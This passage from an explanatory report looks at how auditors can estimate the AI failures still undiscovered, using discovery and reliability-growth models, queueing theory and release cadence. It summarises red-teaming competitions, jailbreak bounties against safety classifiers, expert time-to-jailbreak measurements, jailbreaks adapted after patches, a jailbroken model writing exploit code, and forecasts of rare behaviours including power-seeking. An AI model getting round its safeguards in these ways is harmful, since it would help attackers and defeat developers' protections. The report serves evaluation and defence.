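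Planted failures are a more dependable way to track changes in the search. A company could plant new failures of similar difficulty every quarter and compare the share that auditors find.

| Illustration (invented numbers) | Genuine failures found | Planted failures found |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 30 | 30 of 40 |
| Fourth quarter, if the pool has shrunk | 15 | 30 of 40 |
| Fourth quarter, if the search has weakened | 15 | 15 of 40 |

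This comparison works even if the planted failures are easier to find than the genuine ones, as long as their difficulty stays about the same from quarter to quarter. With only 40 planted failures, chance alone commonly moves the share found by about seven percentage points. A fall from 75% to 68% could therefore easily be chance, but a fall to 38% would be strong evidence that the search had weakened.

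## Do the failures of AI models run out as software bugs do?

Nobody has shown that the failures of AI models run out as software bugs do. Discovery models assume that testers can tell one failure from another and that a repair removes a failure for good. These assumptions are only roughly true of software, and less true of AI models. Auditors can still estimate how often an attack works, or how long experts take to find a successful one, but they don't yet have a sound way to estimate how many failures remain.

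Most of the evidence comes from red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. Much of it concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

### Failures that happen only some of the time

A bug in ordinary software usually appears whenever someone repeats the same steps. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce one unacceptable answer and 99 acceptable ones. If each try has an independent chance p of causing the failure, the chance of seeing it at least once in k tries is

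1 − (1 − p)^k

If a prompt triggers a failure 1% of the time, an auditor has a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once in 100 tries and a 99% chance in 500. An auditor who tries every prompt once will miss most failures of this kind.

The discovery models can still apply when failures are random. Auditors who make ten relevant tries a week at p = 1% have a per-failure detection rate of about 0.1 a week, which the models can handle as they would for any other hard-to-find failure. But randomness makes repairs harder to confirm. Even if a developer's change to the system did nothing, there would be a 37% chance that the next 100 tries all produced acceptable answers. Auditors would need about 300 acceptable answers in a row to bring that chance down to 5%.

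*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that provides data on repeated attempts. The company Gray Swan AI hosted it, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, helped sponsor and judge it. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. Each model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with simulated tools, and participants tried to make it break a stated policy. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The organisers reported a higher average success rate, 12.7%, partly because they divided by user sessions instead of attempts.

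The organisers then chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. A single query caused a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten queries caused one in nearly all scenarios for most models. The two results are consistent, since at least one of ten independent queries with a 20% chance each would succeed 89% of the time. A developer who reported only the single-query figure would make an agent look much safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

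### One weakness or thousands?

The number of failures that the competition found depends on what counts as one. Every model failed in every scenario, which gives at least three possible totals:

| What counts as one failure | Total |
|---|---|
| A successful attempt | over 62,000 |
| A scenario in which a particular model failed | 968 |
| A scenario in which any model failed | 44 |

The organisers had written only 44 scenarios, so the two smaller totals could not have gone any higher, however many weaknesses the models had. A discovery curve based on either total would have flattened even if the models' weaknesses were not running out.

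The largest total includes near-copies. Most attacks were tailored to one scenario and one model, but the organisers also found groups of very similar attacks that worked across at least five scenarios and two models. With small changes, one template succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. An auditor could count this as one failure, because the attacks share a single idea, or as one failure per scenario. Software can group the attacks, but someone has to decide how similar two attacks must be to count as linked. The organisers required a similarity score above 0.9 out of 1, and a different threshold would have produced different groups.

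The choice of what to count as a separate failure can change the shape of a discovery curve. Suppose a red team reports 40 differently worded prompts a week that get past a filter, but the prompts use only five methods in total.

| Illustration (invented numbers): cumulative failures | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting each prompt | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
| Counting each pair of method and task | 12 | 20 | 26 | 30 |
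| Counting each method | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The curve is flat from the second week when failures are counted by method, but rises in a straight line when they are counted by prompt. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report is new would be 100% for prompts and zero for methods, provided that each method had appeared at least twice. The same four weeks of work could therefore support a claim that the search is nearly complete or that it has hardly begun, depending on which is counted.

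*Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) argues that the software idea of a bug fits machine learning poorly, because automated methods can produce large numbers of adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors), so a tester can always find more. The paper proposes judging a test by whether its findings help improve the model, rather than treating finding bugs as the only aim.

People also disagree about what counts as a failure. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for all users until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes the finding as minor, on the grounds that weaker models could do the same and that the safeguards block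 many harmless requests as a margin of safety. It reserves more serious categories for narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of them.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale under which a finding's score can change even if the model doesn't. The score depends partly on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. The finding would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could detect the vulnerability, but it would score zero today because every scanner does. If auditors count only findings above a certain severity, their total can fall simply because other tools have improved.

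Auditors and developers may also disagree about how severe a finding is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience running FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models before release. Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, and that they alone decide when to update their safeguards.

### Repairs that leave the weakness in place

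A programmer can often find and replace the faulty line of code, but an AI developer usually retrains the model or adds a filter, which may block the reported prompts without removing the weakness behind them. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, a side effect that most software patches don't have. Anthropic notes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

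Some repairs make a failure harder to exploit instead of removing it. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the testing company Trajectory Labs had a jailbreak that worked on an earlier version of Fable's safeguards. The launch version stopped it, but the testers adapted it after five more days of work. A strict count would record one failure removed and another discovered. It seems more accurate to say that the same failure took five more days to exploit, but the standard reliability models can't represent this because they assume perfect repair.

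A series of such repairs could keep auditors busy without making the system much safer. Penligent, a security company, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further work to uncover similar ones. These repeated discoveries could come from one persistent weakness or many separate ones.

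Retraining can also bring back old failures. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI, describes testing every model against every attack that has ever worked. If developers published the share of old jailbreaks that worked again after each update, analysts could include these failures in the introduction rate.

### What bounties on safeguards have found

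Unlike most software bounties, several tests of Anthropic's safeguards come with published estimates of the hours people spent searching for failures. The safeguards are classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content.

| Test | Hours | Attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, bounty (results published 2025) | over 3,000 | not given | 0 |
| Public demo, February 2025 | about 3,700 | over 300,000 | 1 |
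| Successor system (2026) | over 1,700 | 198,000 | 0 |
| Cyber safeguards like Fable 5's, public bounty to June 2026 | about 1,000 | about 100,000 | 0 |

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of the first two. In the first, 183 active participants had two months to find a universal jailbreak, one that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded. If discoveries arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T. The participants' 3,000 hours without a success are therefore evidence against a rate above one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, but not against a lower rate. The second, a public demo, had one success in 3,700 hours, which is well below that rate.

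Successes in the demo came late, whereas a declining discovery curve would have put most of them early. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and then four participants did on the sixth and seventh. If the four successes had been equally likely to come on any day, the chance of all of them falling in the last two would have been (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, but participants had to work through the levels in order and could learn from an automated grader, and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. A reliability-growth model fitted to the first five days would have had no successes in its data and no basis for predicting a burst.

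The estimate of effort also depends on whom Anthropic counted. The 3,700 hours come from 339 people who passed at least one level. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours, so each universal jailbreak could have taken nearly three times as many hours to find.

For the successor system, Anthropic reports one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. A single event gives a 95% range for the underlying rate of about one in 8 million attempts to one in 36,000. The apparent improvement over earlier systems may be real, but there are too few discoveries to measure it precisely.

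Participants in the June 2026 bounty attacked an older model, Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable's, and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a specific task. A private bounty on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Yet AISI's experts took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak against Fable's safeguards that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row, though not to complete long tasks reliably. Anthropic notes that bounty participants could not automate their attacks through direct access to the model, or rewind a conversation after a block. Their searching was therefore much less effective per hour than AISI's.

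The wording of instructions can affect how many failures a red team finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an AI attacker 45 sets of instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions were either very general or very specific about the risk than when they were in between. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined harm. Instructions also limit the kinds of failure a team finds, since a team told to look only for physical harm is unlikely to report psychological harm.

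A plateau in new failures may likewise reflect the search method more than the model. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave several methods the same number of queries, and their automated search kept finding new failures after the other methods had levelled off.

### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

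The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which avoids having to count failures. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. The experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first, because a publicly known method worked, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, which required a new method.

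With one time per model, chance could explain some of the gap. If both times came from the same exponential distribution, the second would be at least 40 times the first with probability 1/(1 + 40), or about 2%, so the gap is fairly strong evidence of improvement for these two models. But it is a poor guide to the typical trend, because AISI presents the two models as an example of progress and found much less progress in other systems and categories. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

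Times also vary greatly within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, the speaker says that some kinds of request take only about ten minutes, far less than the kinds developers have worked hardest to guard against. A model's average time would therefore hide where it is weak. The speaker also says that some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

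The 2026 results do not extend the earlier comparison. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to GPT-5.5, but these requests differ from biological ones. For Fable 5, AISI said that it had to adapt its methods substantially to long agent tasks, so the time taken did not measure the safeguards' relative robustness and was not directly comparable with its other tests. To establish a trend, AISI would need to repeat the same task with similarly skilled teams on each new model.

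### Reliability-growth models fitted to machine learning

A few researchers have applied reliability-growth models directly to machine learning. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* mentions an early case from 2018, in which Merkel fitted the Musa-Okumoto model and the S-shaped Gompertz model to California's records of self-driving disengagements. These fits do not estimate the number of distinct weaknesses, because one weakness can cause many disengagements.

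Faddi and colleagues (2025) at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth used image classifiers instead. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They altered images to mislead it, counted the misclassifications and retrained it repeatedly. Their reliability-growth models included covariates such as the strength of the alterations, the mix of attacks and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. These covariates helped the models track the discovery of errors.

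*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* illustrates the approach with models fitted to 90% of such a record and tested on the remaining 10%, which is a test of short-range forecasting. The network's accuracy also fell under attack and recovered with retraining, so a second model was needed to track these changes.

The study shows that analysts can model how errors accumulate when they control the attacks and record their strength. But it counts each misclassified image as a failure, and the researchers could always alter more images. The total therefore depends on how many images they test, so a fitted curve that levels off would not mean that the network had no weaknesses left to find.

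According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, the same tools could work for AI agents if organisations defined in advance what counts as an event, such as an unsafe use of a tool. They would also have to log each occurrence with the effort and version details that any audit estimate needs, including the agent's memory and permissions.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size but likely to appear once millions of people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a way to predict them from smaller samples. For each test query, the method estimates the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour. This is often possible even if the behaviour never occurs in the test, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities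 of the words in an answer gives the probability of that answer.

They then look at how the highest probability in a sample grows with the number of queries, n. Their method comes from extreme-value theory, which hydrologists use to predict rare floods from shorter records. If p is the highest probability expected among n queries, the forecast takes the form

−ln p = cn^(−k)

where c and k are constants that the analyst fits to the test data. On a graph of ln(−ln p) against ln n this is a straight line, which the analyst extends to the number of queries expected in deployment.

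| Illustration (invented numbers): queries | Highest probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

An ordinary test of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing. But the forecast implies that a million queries will include one that triggers the behaviour about once in 60 tries.

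Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by a model to gain power, across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. But errors grow as forecasts extend further beyond the tested queries. If the true figure at 1,000 queries in the illustration were about a third of the measured one, the correct forecast for a million would be 1 in 280, nearly five times lower than the forecast based on the measured figure.

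The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. This assumption would fail if attackers searched for weaknesses and shared what worked, or if the model changed. Analysts must also specify the behaviour in advance, so the method cannot forecast a type of failure that nobody has thought of.

### What auditors can estimate now

Auditors can already model the time to a first failure if they keep records of searches that found nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three teams defeat a safeguard after 4, 9 and 20 hours, and two others give up after 40 hours each. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the estimated average time is the total hours divided by the number of successes, 113/3, or about 38 hours. Leaving out the unsuccessful teams would reduce the estimate to 11 hours. The late burst of successes in Anthropic's demo suggests that the chance per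 hour may rise as people learn, so auditors should check this assumption before relying on the average.

Auditors can also estimate how likely a system is to fail on each attempt, for a defined behaviour, a fixed version of the system and a stated way of choosing prompts. Jones and colleagues' method extends such estimates to larger numbers of queries. With a usage log, auditors could also estimate the rate of failures per hour or per task.

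Auditors cannot yet estimate the total number of failures. To do so, they would need a rule for deciding which successful attacks share a weakness, and evidence that different reviewers apply the rule in the same way. They would also need to log rediscoveries and test a version of the system that does not change while they search.

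## How does the estimate change when new failures keep arriving?

If changes to a system keep adding failures, steady auditing never finds them all. The number of undiscovered failures settles at a level where auditors find failures as fast as developers introduce them. From then on, the number found per week reflects how fast failures arrive, not how many remain hidden. To estimate how many remain hidden, auditors need a second measurement, and they can sometimes use how long failures existed before being found.

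### A pool that refills

In the simplest fixed-pool models, the discovery rate is b times the number of undiscovered failures, U. Adding an introduction rate, r, gives

dU/dt = r − bU

The pool grows when r is larger than bU and shrinks when it is smaller. It stops changing when the two are equal, at

U = r/b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that changes add two failures a week and b is 0.05 a week. The pool of undiscovered failures then approaches 40, whether it starts at 300 or zero, and its distance from 40 halves about every 14 weeks. If it starts at 300, the discovery rate falls from 15 a week and levels off at two, whereas a Goel-Okumoto curve fitted to the early decline would continue towards zero.

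Each failure waits an average of 1/b, or 20 weeks, before somebody finds it. Doubling b halves both the wait and the pool, but not the number of findings:

| Illustration (invented numbers) | Undiscovered pool | Mean age at discovery | Findings a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new failures a week, b = 0.05 | 40 | 20 weeks | 2 |
| Search twice as effective | 20 | 10 weeks | 2 |
| Search half as effective | 80 | 40 weeks | 2 |
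| Twice as many new failures | 80 | 20 weeks | 4 |

A change in the search affects the number of weekly findings only temporarily. If b doubles, findings jump from two a week to four, then drift back to two as the pool shrinks. Halving b cuts them to one a week, and they recover as the pool grows. Two years after halving its effort, an audit team would again report almost two failures a week, but the pool would be nearly twice as large.

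The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, may be going through a surge of this kind. According to TechSpot (2026), researchers found about 500 vulnerabilities per release between versions 6.9 and 6.19, and the number fixed per release has since risen to nearly 2,000 as people began using AI systems to search for them. In the model, quadrupling b and changing nothing else would produce the same jump, followed by a return to about 500. The number would stay higher if the new tools also found vulnerabilities that earlier searches could not, or if developers were introducing more.

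Discoveries can keep pace with new failures even when each failure takes years to find. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) put the typical delay before an open-source vulnerability is discovered at about four years. It inferred that if developers introduce vulnerabilities at a constant rate, the discovery rate must lag significantly behind. In the model, with a four-year delay and two new failures a week, the pool levels off at about 416 undiscovered failures, and people then find two a week. Discoveries do lag while a system is young or while developers are introducing failures at a rising rate, but the length of the delay isn't enough to tell whether either is happening.

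### Estimating the pool from the age of failures

In every row of the table, the pool equals the number of findings per week multiplied by their mean age. This relation, known in queueing theory as Little's law, holds for any system in a steady state, even if some failures are much harder to find than others. It leaves out failures that nobody ever finds.

To use it, auditors must know when each failure entered the system. Software researchers find this out by tracing faulty lines back through the change history. For an AI model, auditors could run a newly discovered attack against saved copies of earlier versions and date the failure to the first version on which the attack works. They would need to repeat each test enough times to allow for chance.

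The estimate is too low while a system is young. Suppose a new system gains one easy failure (b = 0.1) and one hard failure (b = 0.01) each week. The pool will eventually settle at 110 failures, 100 of them hard. After a year it has reached about 50, but no failure can be more than 52 weeks old. Auditors are then finding 1.4 failures a week with a mean age of 13.8 weeks, which implies a pool of only 19.

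Counts of newly introduced bugs are also incomplete for recent releases. When Linux developers fix a bug, they usually note which earlier change introduced it. In *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, Corbet (2022) used these notes to compare how many older bugs each release fixed with how many new ones it introduced. Fixes seemed to exceed introductions from version 5.1 onwards, but Corbet warned against trusting this result because developers had not yet found many of the recent bugs. The data behind the article, LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release*, lists 2,112 fixes and only 242 introductions for version 6.0, which was two months old at the time. For older releases, the number of introductions had levelled off at between 1,200 and 1,400. When Corbet (2025) repeated the analysis in *Development statistics for 6.17*, the apparent crossover had moved to version 5.8.

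An analyst can use the model to make a rough correction for failures not yet found. A failure introduced s weeks ago has had a probability of 1 − e^(−bs) of being found, so dividing the number found by this probability gives an estimate of the number introduced. If auditors know of eight failures introduced ten weeks ago and b is 0.05, the probability is 39% and the estimate is about 20. The correction is less reliable when detection rates vary.

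The ages of discovered bugs are just as easy to misread. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) collected 125,183 Linux fixes and found that the bugs had lasted 2.1 years on average. Among fixes from 2025 alone, the average was 2.8 years. Qu attributes the difference to very old bugs found in 2025. It probably also arises because the records start in 2005, so a fix from 2010 could not reveal a bug more than about five years old.

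Qu also reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022, and calls this real progress. But Corbet traces the current form of the notes to October 2013, so the records could hardly show a 2010 bug fixed within a year. The 69% is also a share of only the 2022 bugs found so far, so it will fall as more are found.

Comparisons between versions are fairer when every version is followed for the same length of time. For example, an auditor could compare the number of failures found within 26 weeks of each release and leave out any release less than 26 weeks old.

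### What measured lifetimes reveal

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects and estimated lifetimes for 5,436 of them. A lifetime runs from the change that introduced the vulnerability to the one that fixed it, so it includes repair time. For most of these, they used an automated method to estimate when the vulnerability was introduced from the project's change history. In a test on 1,171 vulnerabilities with known dates, the method was off by 117 days on average. The errors had a standard deviation of more than two and a half years, so the method is useful for estimating average lifetimes but not individual ones.

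The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or about 4.1 years. Means for individual projects ranged from 758 days for Chromium to 3,169 days for Tcpdump, a tool for examining network traffic. The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of them.

A constant introduction rate and a single detection rate would produce this shape, with b at about 0.005 a week, but so would steady growth. If introductions rise by a fixed proportion g each year, a larger share of the pool is recent, and the mean age at discovery is

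1/(b + g)

instead of 1/b, with b now measured per year. If introductions doubled every six years, g would be 0.116, and a measured mean of 4.1 years would imply that failures really wait about 7.8 years. In a fast-growing system, the age of the findings makes the search look better than it is.

Vulnerability lifetimes rose by about 43 days a year, and Alexopoulos and colleagues consider two explanations. The optimistic one is that developers fix vulnerabilities faster than they introduce them, so more of those left to find are old. The pessimistic one is that developers keep introducing vulnerabilities at a similar or higher rate while existing ones age along with the code. The researchers consider the pessimistic explanation more likely because the distribution of lifetimes stayed exponential. But if introductions fell by a steady proportion each year (negative g), the mean would rise without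 changing that shape. The optimistic explanation therefore remains possible, although a sudden drop in introductions would have altered the distribution.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also looked for the effect of modern fuzzers, which came into wide use around 2016. They expected vulnerability lifetimes to rise as fuzzers uncovered old memory errors, and then to fall. But in Linux, memory-related vulnerabilities followed the same trend as the rest. New fuzzing methods kept uncovering old vulnerabilities years later, which may have prolonged the initial rise. Many bugs that fuzzers catch early never enter the public list of vulnerabilities.

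Following one release at a time gives stronger evidence against a single detection rate. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) is based on a log of 90,760 fixes and models 53 releases. From 200 days after a release, the cumulative number of fixes grew roughly as

t^0.34

where t is the number of days since release. At that pace, a release must become nearly eight times as old for its total number of fixes to double. With a single b, the total would instead approach a limit exponentially. Some bugs are probably much harder to find than others, though growth in the number of people using each release may also have kept discoveries coming.

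Google (2024) used the exponential model to estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Google calculated these figures from the mean lifetime of a vulnerability and did not count them directly. If that lifetime is L years, a share e^(−5/L) of vulnerabilities remains after five years, so lifetimes of 4.1 and 2.5 years give the 3.4-fold and 7.4-fold reductions.

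Measured ages also show that many bugs are young, but they don't quite fit the formula. Google (2021) found that about half of Android's memory-safety bugs, which are errors in how a program uses memory, were less than a year old. An exponential distribution with a mean of 2.5 years would put only a third of them under a year. The share of young bugs could be higher because some bugs are much easier to find than others, because Android was adding code quickly, or because people searched new code harder.

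Android's later history illustrates what happens when the introduction rate falls. Around 2019, its developers began to write more new code in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors, and left most of the old code in place. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% of Android's total in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and their number also fell, despite a slight rise in 2023. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports a share below 20% for 2025. The model predicts such a decline, because old failures run out once few new ones replace them. But Google was also making its old code safer during those years, so the change of language may not explain the whole decline.

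Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on one vulnerability in about five million lines, and developers caught it before release. People have also had less time to find bugs in the newer Rust code, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

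### Adding a queue for checking and repair

Once auditors report a finding, it waits for someone to check and repair it. In a simple random queue, findings arrive independently of one another, and a team handles them one at a time. The time each one takes is random, with short times the most common. If the team's capacity exceeds the number of arrivals, the mean time from arrival to completed repair, in weeks, is

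1/(capacity per week − findings per week)

With two findings a week, small differences in capacity matter a great deal:

| Illustration (invented numbers): weekly capacity | Mean time to repair | Mean backlog | Mean time if findings arrive in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 weeks | 4 | 6 weeks |
| 2.1 | 10 weeks | 20 | 30 weeks |
| 1.8 | no limit | grows by about 10 a year | no limit |

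Cutting capacity by 16%, from 2.5 to 2.1, makes the wait five times as long. If capacity falls below two, the backlog grows without limit. The wait also triples when findings arrive in groups, even though the weekly average stays the same. Such grouping is likely when one new attack method exposes several failures.

The queue also matters for the choice between better searching and safer development. Doubling b and halving the introduction rate both reduce the pool from 40 to 20. But in the long run, the team still has two findings a week to repair if b doubles, and only one if introductions halve. At a capacity of 2.1 repairs a week, halving introductions would cut the mean time to repair from ten weeks to less than one.

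Real queues are less regular. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, studied more than 4,000 vulnerabilities from a Google fuzzing service and several years of security tickets from a logistics company. In both datasets, work arrived in bursts, some repairs took extremely long, and the pattern changed over time. The researchers therefore divided each record into periods of fairly stable behaviour and fitted a separate queueing model to each.

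The logistics company's staffing and output records made it possible to check the results. In the two longer periods, the estimates of daily capacity were within 10% of recorded output. In the 24 weeks between them, which included the company's switch to remote work at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the estimate was 32.9 tickets a day, but the company completed only 23.6. The method thus worked much better in stable periods than during an upheaval.

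Output can also be a poor measure of capacity. The company's output fell by more than half between the first and last periods, but its staff shrank by only about 14% and its backlog also fell. If the team had lost half its capacity, the backlog would probably have grown, so a drop in incoming tickets is a likelier explanation. To estimate capacity from completed repairs, auditors should use periods when the team always had work waiting.

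Average repair times can mislead as well, because the slowest repairs are often unfinished when an analyst calculates the average. Survival analysis keeps the unfinished cases in the calculation. Suppose that a team repairs ten of 20 findings after one week. Five of the others are too recent to follow any further, and the team repairs one of the remaining five in week 4. The 11 completed repairs took an average of 1.3 weeks, but the estimated chance that a finding is still open after four weeks is

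10/20 × 4/5 = 40%

*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) applied survival analysis to 6,464 Linux vulnerabilities, measuring how long each took to fix from the date it entered the code. Developers fixed newer versions of the kernel sooner, and severity scores had almost no association with the speed of a fix. Survival analysis can account for known failures that nobody has repaired, but not for undiscovered ones.

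### Faghani's model of faster discovery

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, combines a refilling pool with limited repair capacity to study what happens when AI speeds up discovery. AI multiplies the detection rate by k, and a share θ of discoveries are valid and worth acting on. The repair queue therefore receives θkbU findings a week, and the backlog starts to grow when k exceeds

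capacity/(θbU)

With a pool of 40, b = 0.05, a capacity of 2.5 and every finding worth acting on, this limit is 1.25. Doubling the search's effectiveness would temporarily overload the team. Faghani distinguishes this temporary shock, which occurs as a faster search drains the existing pool, from the continuing flow of findings from new releases.

The size of the shock depends on spare capacity. If b doubles, findings rise to four a week, then decline towards two. The next table leaves out random variation and is for a team that starts with no backlog.

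| Illustration (invented numbers): weekly capacity | Backlog stops growing | Largest backlog | Backlog cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Week 14 | 8 | Week 39 |
| 2.1 | Week 30 | 16 | Week 200 |

Both teams can handle the long-run rate of two findings a week, but the second would need almost four years to clear the backlog from a single improvement in the search.

Faghani's pool also loses vulnerabilities that disappear before anyone finds them, so a better search permanently raises the number of findings per week. Suppose that two failures arrive each week, that auditors find each undiscovered failure at a rate b of 0.05 a week, and that changes remove each one at the same rate. In the long run, the auditors find one failure a week. If they double b, they find more failures before changes remove them, and the long-run figure rises to 1.33 a week.

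The rest of Faghani's results come from simulations with invented parameters. Faghani describes these as a check on how the model behaves, not a measurement of real risk. The simulations cover 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, with vulnerabilities discovered up to ten times faster than normal. Unrepaired vulnerabilities make it easier for attackers to spread between systems. As discovery sped up, the backlog and the number of compromised systems increased.

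Faghani concludes that segmentation, which weakens the links between systems, can reduce compromise more than faster repair can in networks with a few highly connected hubs. But when discovery was eight times faster in such a network, doubling repair capacity gave a lower risk score (0.66) than segmentation did (0.83), and combining the two gave 0.62. Even with both defences, attackers had compromised a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, within three time steps. The parameters therefore describe an extreme case, and the equations are more useful to auditors than the scores.

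### When each release replaces the system

A new AI model may replace the old one entirely and bring its own set of failures. The pool of failures is then fixed within each release, so the Goel-Okumoto model applies. If every release starts with N undiscovered failures and lasts T weeks, Ne^(−bT) of them remain unfound when the next release arrives. Using invented values of 40 failures per release and a weekly detection rate b of 0.05, about 11 remain after 26 weeks and 28 after seven. To get down to 11 in seven weeks, auditors would need to raise b to 0.186, because b × T must stay the same. If b is proportional to effort, they would have to search about 3.7 times as much each week. Anthropic's 2026 releases of Mythos came 12 and then ten weeks apart. With the same invented values, a ten-week interval would leave about 24 failures unfound.

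| Illustration (invented numbers) | 26-week releases, b = 0.05 | 7-week releases, b = 0.05 | 7-week releases, b = 0.186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfound when the next release arrives | 11 | 28 | 11 |
| Average number unfound during a release | 22 | 34 | 22 |
| Findings a week | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Mean age at discovery | 10.3 weeks | 3.3 weeks | 2.8 weeks |

When the developer moves from 26-week to seven-week releases and the auditors change nothing, both of their usual indicators seem to improve. They find more failures each week because they spend more of their time on fresh releases, where many failures are easy to find. The failures they find are also younger, because none can be older than seven weeks. Yet users face more undiscovered failures. Comparing releases at the same age avoids the false impression of improvement, since auditors find 30% of a release's failures in its first seven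 weeks under either schedule.

Matching the old result also creates more repair work. Auditors who achieved the higher detection rate would report 4.2 failures a week, nearly four times as many as under the old schedule. A repair team that can fix 2.5 failures a week could keep up under the old schedule but would now fall further behind with every release.

Most releases probably fall somewhere between complete replacement and gradual change. If a share c of the unfound failures passes to the next release, and each release adds n new ones, the number at the start of a release settles at

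n/(1 − ce^(−bT))

For example, if half of the unfound failures carry over and each seven-week release adds 20, auditors face about 31 at the start of each release and leave 22 unfound at the end. If nothing carried over, they would start with 20 and leave 14.

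## How soon does an audit result expire, and what carries over to the next version?

In the last example, half of the undetected failures carried over to the next release. That share is unknown for real AI systems, but researchers have begun repeating old tests on newer models to see which results still hold. Many results changed within about a year, sometimes even though the model's name stayed the same.

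### How often developers release new models

Like Anthropic, some other developers replace their models within months. According to Facchini's list of release dates, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days later. Mistral, by contrast, took about a year to replace the large model it released in November 2024. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined four families of open models, whose weights anyone can download, and found gaps of zero to nine months between successive generations, with a median of about four.

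Old models also become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in the study no longer accepted queries by August 17, 2026, so nobody could rerun the original tests on them in the same way.

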